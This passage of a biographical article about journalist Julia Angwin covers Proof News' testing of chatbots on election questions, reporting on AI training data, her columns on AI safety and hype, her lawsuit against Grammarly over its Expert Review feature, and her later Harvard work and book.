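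She was also less strict about funding than in 2018. Proof News' *Donors* page lists foundations such as Sloan and Surdna, but also DuckDuckGo, whose search engine competes with Google's. Proof says it keeps donors out of its news decisions.

### Testing AI models on election questions

Proof's first investigation examined how well AI models answered questions a voter might have. Angwin and Palta worked with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, whose lab at the Institute for Advanced Study partnered with Proof on the project. In January 2024 they brought more than 40 people to Columbia University, including state and local election officials, AI researchers and journalists.

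The team wrote software that sent each question to five models at once: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The team took many of the questions from election offices' lists of frequent questions and common misconceptions, and the experts added others. Groups of two to six people then checked the answers and voted on whether each was inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased. They rated 130 answers to 26 questions.

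Majorities of raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 38 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. All five models failed to explain that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places. Four wrongly told voters that registration in Nevada would close weeks before election day, without mentioning that the state allows people to register that day. Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*.

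GPT-4 did best, with 5 of its 26 answers (19 percent) inaccurate. Nearly half of Claude's answers were inaccurate, as were more than 60 percent of the answers from each of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. GPT-4's lead over those three is too large to be explained by chance, but the differences among them could easily be.

Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* openly acknowledges the test's weak points. The questions were not a random sample of what voters ask. The raters knew which model had written each answer, and they voted aloud or by raising their hands, so they could influence one another. The hypothesis that the models "cannot consistently produce accurate, useful, and fair information" was also easy to confirm, since a handful of bad answers would have been enough. A more informative test would have put the same 26 questions to a search engine and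 compared the error rates.

Each company received its model's answers and ratings before publication. Only Meta disputed the method. Its spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the team had used the interface for software developers instead of Meta AI, the company's public chatbot. His objection was fair regarding what Meta AI's users would see, but developers were building public products on these models, and Llama 2 already ran in other companies' chatbots.

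Proof tested AI models on election topics several more times that year. Proof News' *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates*, from August 2024, found misleading information in 30 percent of answers about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. In October, Proof reported problems with answers in Spanish. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* notes that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, also found problems with responses to more than 60 percent of 77 election questions. This is useful support for Proof's findings, though two of the group's staff had been among Proof's original testers. Much better models have since replaced all five, and chatbots now routinely search the web, which helps with details that change at every election, such as polling places, so the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026.

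### YouTube subtitles

In July 2024, Annie Gilbertson and Alex Reisner reported in a story Proof co-published with Wired that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and other companies had trained AI models on subtitles from YouTube videos. Quartz reported that the dataset contained subtitles from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels. YouTube's rules forbid taking its content without permission. Proof also published an online search tool for creators to check whether the dataset included their videos.

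The programmer Simon Willison thought Proof's story was "nothing new". In *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, he pointed out that the subtitles came without any video and were part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text that was already four years old. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Apple, and others allegedly trained AI using 173,000 YouTube videos* reported that Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had themselves disclosed their use of the Pile. Proof added the connection to particular people. Willison found the response notable, with creators as prominent as Marques Brownlee, who had 19 million subscribers, making videos about the story. This fits Angwin's rule that a subject can be important without being secret.

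A month later Gilbertson and Palta reported on documents that showed Nvidia collecting YouTube videos on a huge scale for a video model. In November 2025 a group of YouTubers sued Nvidia over that kind of copying. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) describes a complaint about millions of videos. The complaint cites leaked messages published by another outlet, 404 Media, so it would be wrong to credit the lawsuit to the subtitles story.

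### Proof in 2026

Angwin had planned for Proof to cover climate change and corporate accountability as well as technology, but almost all of its work in 2024 was about technology, especially AI. In April 2026 she published a note headed "Proof News is Back", which suggests there had been a break. She said Proof would spend the year on how AI is changing work. The Proof News home page now describes its subject as "the social impacts of AI".

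Angwin no longer holds both of Proof News' original top titles. The site's *Team* page lists her as founder and executive director, and Gilbertson as the managing editor who leads projects and investigations. Palta is editor-at-large. Both members of the advisory board, Evelyn Larrubia and Aaron Sankin, used to work at The Markup.

The 2026 stories cover hotel housekeepers who now clean in an order set by an app, nurses who unplugged a hospital robot, and women in India who must pass a face scan to receive food benefits. In October Proof News covered job applicants who want to know why AI tools rejected them. Many of these stories rely on interviews, company figures, or court and financial records, so they are closer to conventional investigative reporting than the election test was.

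Proof has also tested Angwin's belief, stated in her farewell letter to The Markup's readers, that showing her work builds trust. Proof and researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, ran experiments in which 2,000 American adults from YouGov's survey panel saw news videos and 1,600 read articles. They added labels that disclosed sources or reporting standards, then measured trust, how transparent people found the work and whether they would share it.

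久遠 (2026) reported on a Japanese trade site, in *ニュース動画に出典表示を加えると視聴者の信頼度が向上、米成人2000人調査 Proof News*, that adding a list of sources to a video's description or a label about reporting standards raised all three measures. The labels did little on articles. Reactions varied with people's politics and trust in science, and on articles about contested subjects the labels backfired even among Democrats. Proof had an interest in a better result, which makes the disappointing findings on articles easier to believe. Angwin had promised an ingredients label with Proof's work in every format, and these results suggest such disclosures may do more for its videos than for its articles.

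## Opinion writing, the Grammarly lawsuit and Harvard, 2023 to 2026

Angwin began writing for The New York Times opinion pages in February 2023, the month she left The Markup. She also joined Columbia Journalism School's Brown Institute as an entrepreneur-in-residence. As a columnist, she could argue for changes in the law, which she had mostly left to lawyers and legislators in her investigations.

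### Platform immunity and AI safety

Her first column, "It's Time to Tear Up Big Tech's Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card," came out as the Supreme Court was about to hear Gonzalez v. Google. The case concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that the law should not protect YouTube when its software recommended Islamic State videos.

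Angwin's example was the discriminatory Facebook ads she bought in 2016. She told her newsletter's readers in *An update from Julia Angwin* that Facebook still hadn't fully fixed the algorithms behind them. The example suits her argument because the advertiser wrote the housing ad, but Facebook supplied the menu of groups to exclude. The court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230, which left the immunity unchanged.

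In another newsletter, Angwin welcomed the end of an "era of tech impunity" and blamed the country for failing to impose any legal restrictions on the big technology companies. That is too strong, because Facebook changed its advertising system under pressure from fair housing law, and Angwin's own case against Grammarly rests partly on a New York statute more than a century old.

In her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*, Angwin opposed a TikTok ban, warned of threats to encrypted messaging, and in November 2023 wrote about the leadership crisis at OpenAI.

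A month before that crisis, Angwin had written a column challenging the meaning of "AI safety". The British government was about to host a summit on the risks of the most advanced models, and she thought the organizers were focusing on the wrong risks. In her summary of the column, *Redefining AI Safety* (2023), she wrote that people worried about computers becoming too smart and taking over, when computers that were too dumb were already doing harm.

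Her main example was driverless cars. Federal rules covered a car's hardware but not the software that drove it, and states tested human drivers but not computer ones. San Francisco's fire chief testified that the cars had interfered with firefighting 55 times that year. In one incident report, firefighters wrote that two of the cars had blocked an ambulance and that the delay contributed to a pedestrian's death. The operator, Cruise, disputed this.

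Angwin proposed testing each AI system for the job it would do, an idea that drew on work by the software safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf. Software that drives a car, in her view, should at least face the vision, written and road tests that people take. Anyone who wants to use ChatGPT for medical diagnosis should ask how well it diagnoses. She cited a study that put its accuracy at 60 percent, and thought even that was generous because the researchers had given it classic symptoms. She argued that, approached this way, AI safety is a "solvable problem".

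This is close to what she had done as a reporter with COMPAS and Facebook's advertisements, and it works best when a product has one purpose. A chatbot has thousands of uses, so a regulator would have to guess which to test, and a model that can help someone write malware is dangerous whatever its maker sells it for. Angwin did accept that advanced models might pose significant threats later. Her argument was about priorities, and it doesn't rule out testing the models as well as the cars.

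### The 2024 column on AI hype

In 2023, prominent researchers called for a six-month pause in AI development because they feared the systems would become too powerful. In May 2024, Angwin wrote in *Press Pause on the Silicon Valley Hype Machine* that the real question was whether AI was "too stupid and unreliable to be useful". She compared it to a bad intern and to the Roomba, a robot vacuum that does a passable job when no guests are expected.

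Her most detailed evidence concerned Devin, which the startup Cognition had promoted as an "AI software engineer". Cognition posted a video of Devin doing a job from a freelancing site. Angwin explained in her newsletter, *AI is Not Living Up to Its Hype* (2024), that the programmer Carl Brown then did the same job in 36 minutes. Devin had apparently taken more than six hours, partly because it wrote faulty code that it then had to debug. It had also missed instructions in the client's files. The engineer who had posted the job said Devin completed only part of it, and Cognition admitted that Devin was often inefficient and made mistakes.

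She also cited two re-examinations of famous results. Chemists had found little that was new, credible and useful among more than two million compounds that Google said its AI had discovered. The researcher Eric Martínez had put GPT-4 in the 48th percentile on the bar exam, while OpenAI had claimed the 90th. His figure is harsher than it looks because it compares GPT-4 only with people who passed. Among all first-time test takers, he estimated that it ranked at about the 62nd percentile.

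Angwin also drew on her own experience, writing that AI could often produce a decent first draft but that correcting it took almost as long as doing the work herself. She told The Journalist's Resource, in the interview *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism*, that reporters must already know the facts to catch a chatbot's errors, so they might as well write the sentence themselves. She didn't expect to use generative AI for stories or headlines at Proof News, but she was happy to use statistical techniques such as decision trees and to have programmers check their code with an AI assistant.

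In the same interview she said these systems produce plausible text with "no relationship to the truth". The results of her own newsroom's election test don't support that, because raters had found only a minority of GPT-4's answers inaccurate, far fewer than if its text were unconnected to the facts.

Some technology writers were hostile to the column. Steven Levy answered with "It's Time to Believe the AI Hype" and compared her piece to Clifford Stoll's notorious 1995 essay dismissing the internet. M.G. Siegler described the exchange in *The Overwhelming Chaos of AI is Underwhelming* and called her column "utterly ridiculous".

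Much of the piece was fair as a description of the tools available in May 2024, but its forecast was weak. Angwin suggested that AI might not get much better soon, because companies were running out of data and energy and because lawsuits might force them to withdraw good training material. She thought mediocre AI was "just as likely" as the transformation the companies promised. She also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 was the dumbest model anyone would ever have to use again. He turned out to be right, but she treated the remark as the usual promise that something useful was just around the corner.

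The change has been greatest in programming, where Angwin thought Devin had shown that AI products fell short of their promise. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. An assistant whose work took longer to correct than to replace could not have reached that share.

Later evidence better supports a narrower version of her complaint, that people should judge AI by the finished work after counting the time spent fixing it. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

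Angwin's own habits seem to have shifted a little, though hardly enough to count as a retraction. In March 2026 she mentioned that she had learned about the law behind her Grammarly lawsuit from a few Google searches and "AI summaries", though she still hired a lawyer.

### What Grammarly did with her name

The lawsuit grew out of a complaint she had been making for some time, that AI companies take people's work without asking. In the 2024 interview, she worried that the use of her articles as training material would make her "an unpaid worker" for them. The lawsuit was instead about the use of her name by Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by a company called Superhuman.

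Grammarly launched Expert Review in August 2025 as a feature for customers who paid $12 a month. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. When a customer entered a piece of writing, Grammarly said it was "finding experts to review your piece". It then said it was applying ideas from particular people and showed a short biography of each. Comments appeared beside the text under those people's names. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button that inserted sample wording into the document.

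The "experts" included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the late author bell hooks. A language model wrote all the advice. According to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), a disclaimer stated that the references to experts did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. The post also reprinted long extracts from Angwin's Times column about the case.

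Angwin found out on March 9, 2026, from Casey Newton's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* (2026). Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had discovered that he was one of the experts, and his tests showed that Angwin was too. The company told him it would let people opt out, but those who didn't know they were included wouldn't know to do so.

A friend sent Angwin screenshots of the advice that appeared under her name. Some of it was bland, such as a suggestion to sharpen the opening. But for a news article about hospital websites sending private health information to Facebook, Grammarly proposed a new first sentence about an invented patient named Laura. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), Angwin called this deception, not editing. A reporter who accepted the suggestion would have published a fabrication, apparently on Angwin's advice.

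### Angwin v. Superhuman Platform

Angwin sued on March 11, 2026, in federal court in Manhattan, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent. She believes there are at least several hundred such people. Her lawyer was Peter Romer-Friedman, who had worked on the Facebook discrimination cases.

The case turns on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of his or her name, image or identity. Copyright would not have fitted well, since it protects what a writer has written and not the writer's name. The complaint relies on three versions of the right:

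- New York's Civil Rights Law bars the use of a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. The person can sue to stop it and recover damages, and a jury can add punitive damages if the use was knowing.
- California's Civil Code makes a company liable if it knowingly uses someone's name in products, or to sell them, without prior consent.
- California's judge-made law requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage, without consent, and that this injured her.

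As a fallback, the complaint also accuses Superhuman of unjust enrichment and asks for its profits from the feature.

Superhuman had announced earlier on March 11 that it was disabling Expert Review, after a week of public criticism, so Angwin can't take credit for the withdrawal. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized and said the feature had "missed the mark", according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He also said that it had had very little usage and that the legal claims were "without merit". Withdrawing the feature does not undo the seven months in which the company sold it. Low usage could reduce what the company owes, but it has little bearing on whether the company needed permission.

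Superhuman's best argument is probably that it was only referring to published work, which companies can do. A commenter on Language Log pointed out that a business could lawfully sell software that applies the rules in Strunk and White's style guide, and say so, without paying the authors' heirs. Expert Review went further by putting a living person's name next to comments on a customer's draft that the person had never seen. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that the names were there to make the AI's feedback seem more credible. He has an interest in saying so, since he worked with a company that pays scholars for recorded commentary, but the design is hard to explain any other way.

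For Angwin herself, the New York claim looks stronger than the California one. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, the lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026) explains that California courts protect uses that add significant creative elements to a person's identity, while New York has no such protection. In New York, a company needs written consent for any use that counts as advertising or trade. Superhuman would therefore have to show that Expert Review was something else, such as news or commentary, which is difficult for a paid editing tool. Schneider also notes that in 2025 the same federal court let publicity claims proceed against Lovo, an AI company that had cloned actors' voices.

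The nationwide class may be harder to win. Angwin wants California law to cover everyone, arguing that Superhuman built and ran the feature there. According to Schneider, most courts apply the law of the state where the person lives. If the judge does the same, he may have to apply the laws of dozens of states, and Superhuman could argue that one class action can't handle them all. Angwin's complaint also proposes a separate subclass of New York residents, which partly addresses this problem.

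Angwin told readers that everyone affected would automatically be included once the judge certified the class, but the judge, John G. Koeltl, doesn't have to certify it. Nobody outside the company has a full list of the people affected. Her lawyers hope to get one through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. In June 2026, Law360's case page for *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) still showed coverage of the filing and nothing later.

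### The call for a federal right

Two days after suing, Angwin argued in the Times for a national right of publicity. At least 25 states have such laws, she wrote, but some cover only advertising and others only celebrities. An extract in FlowingData's *why sue grammarly* (2026) gives her objections to two bills then before Congress. The No Fakes Act would ban unauthorized digital replicas of people but would not cover names in a text service like Grammarly. The SAFE Act would protect only the names of student athletes.

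In the same column, Angwin wrote that she would normally call for new laws after a story like this, but that here an old one could be enough. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, argued in an April 2026 post that existing law is probably enough. A win for Angwin would support the group's view only for people in states with laws as strong as New York's. It would not help a writer whose state protects only celebrities, and that gap is the better argument for a federal law. Angwin was also suing to enforce the right she was arguing for, which she disclosed in the headline.

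### Harvard and the study of online creators

Angwin had meanwhile become a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where she studied how people who publish on YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms win their audiences' trust. Her report, *The Future of Trustworthy Information: Learning from Online Content Creators*, came out in December 2024.

Angwin had interviewed a panel of creators and described two of the lessons to The Journalist's Resource. Creators answer their audiences directly, while many newsrooms have closed their comment sections because moderating them is so much work. Creators also don't assume that anyone trusts them, so they start by putting their evidence on camera. Angwin concluded that journalists should try to earn trust story by story instead of relying on their institution's reputation. Interviews with successful creators can show what they think works, but not whether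 it does, and the same habits could also help a persuasive person who is wrong.

In early 2026 she became the founding director of the Shorenstein Center's program on independent media, now called the Independent Media + Audience Project. The center's *Announcing new program on independent media* lists three research subjects: who supplies information to the public, how standards of reporting are changing, and what independent media do for democracy. Rina Palta moved from Proof News to become the project's senior data scientist.

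Angwin gave her reasons in *Rethinking the News* (2026), writing that the journalism she grew up in was "on its deathbed" and that Americans increasingly got their information from people who don't call themselves journalists. She had just written a Times column about what she called a "phone war", in which citizens film the police and use the footage to contest the government's account of events. Yet there was very little independent information about who watches what, because the platforms keep most of it private. She had faced much the same obstacle with web trackers in 2010, though what people watch is harder to observe from outside than what a website installs.

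### *On Courage*

Angwin's third book, *On Courage: How to Be a Dissident in an Age of Fear*, was scheduled for publication on June 30, 2026. She wrote it with Ami Fields-Meyer, a former senior White House adviser. They interviewed more than 100 dissidents from around the world and drew 16 practical lessons, as she explained in *My new book, ON COURAGE, is available for pre-order* (2026).

The book treats courage as something people can learn. The dissidents described how they had managed their fear and stayed hopeful, often at great personal sacrifice. Angwin and Fields-Meyer define dissent broadly. Caring for neighbors, organizing colleagues, testifying in court and recording state violence all count as much as marching.

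In her interview with Breaking Math, Angwin connected this to her earlier work. She argued that authoritarians now take control of information before turning to police repression, so the companies that decide what people see online matter a great deal. For safety, she advised combining several imperfect precautions, such as putting a password on a messaging app and having a neighbor keep watch. She also warned against waiting for the perfect act of resistance. She said that the man who faced the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 did not succeed, while a young protester in Nepal did, and that nobody could have known the outcomes beforehand.

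That example also points to the limits of the book's evidence. People who became known as dissidents can explain how they kept going, but their accounts don't show how many others did the same things and gave up, went to prison or changed nothing. A reporter who had tested COMPAS would want that comparison before calling the lessons effective, so they are better read as advice from experienced people.

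The book is also more openly political than her newsroom work. In 2019 she had accused Gardner of wanting to turn The Markup into a cause. By 2026 she was happy to say that she favored democracy and opposed authoritarianism, and to argue from that position.
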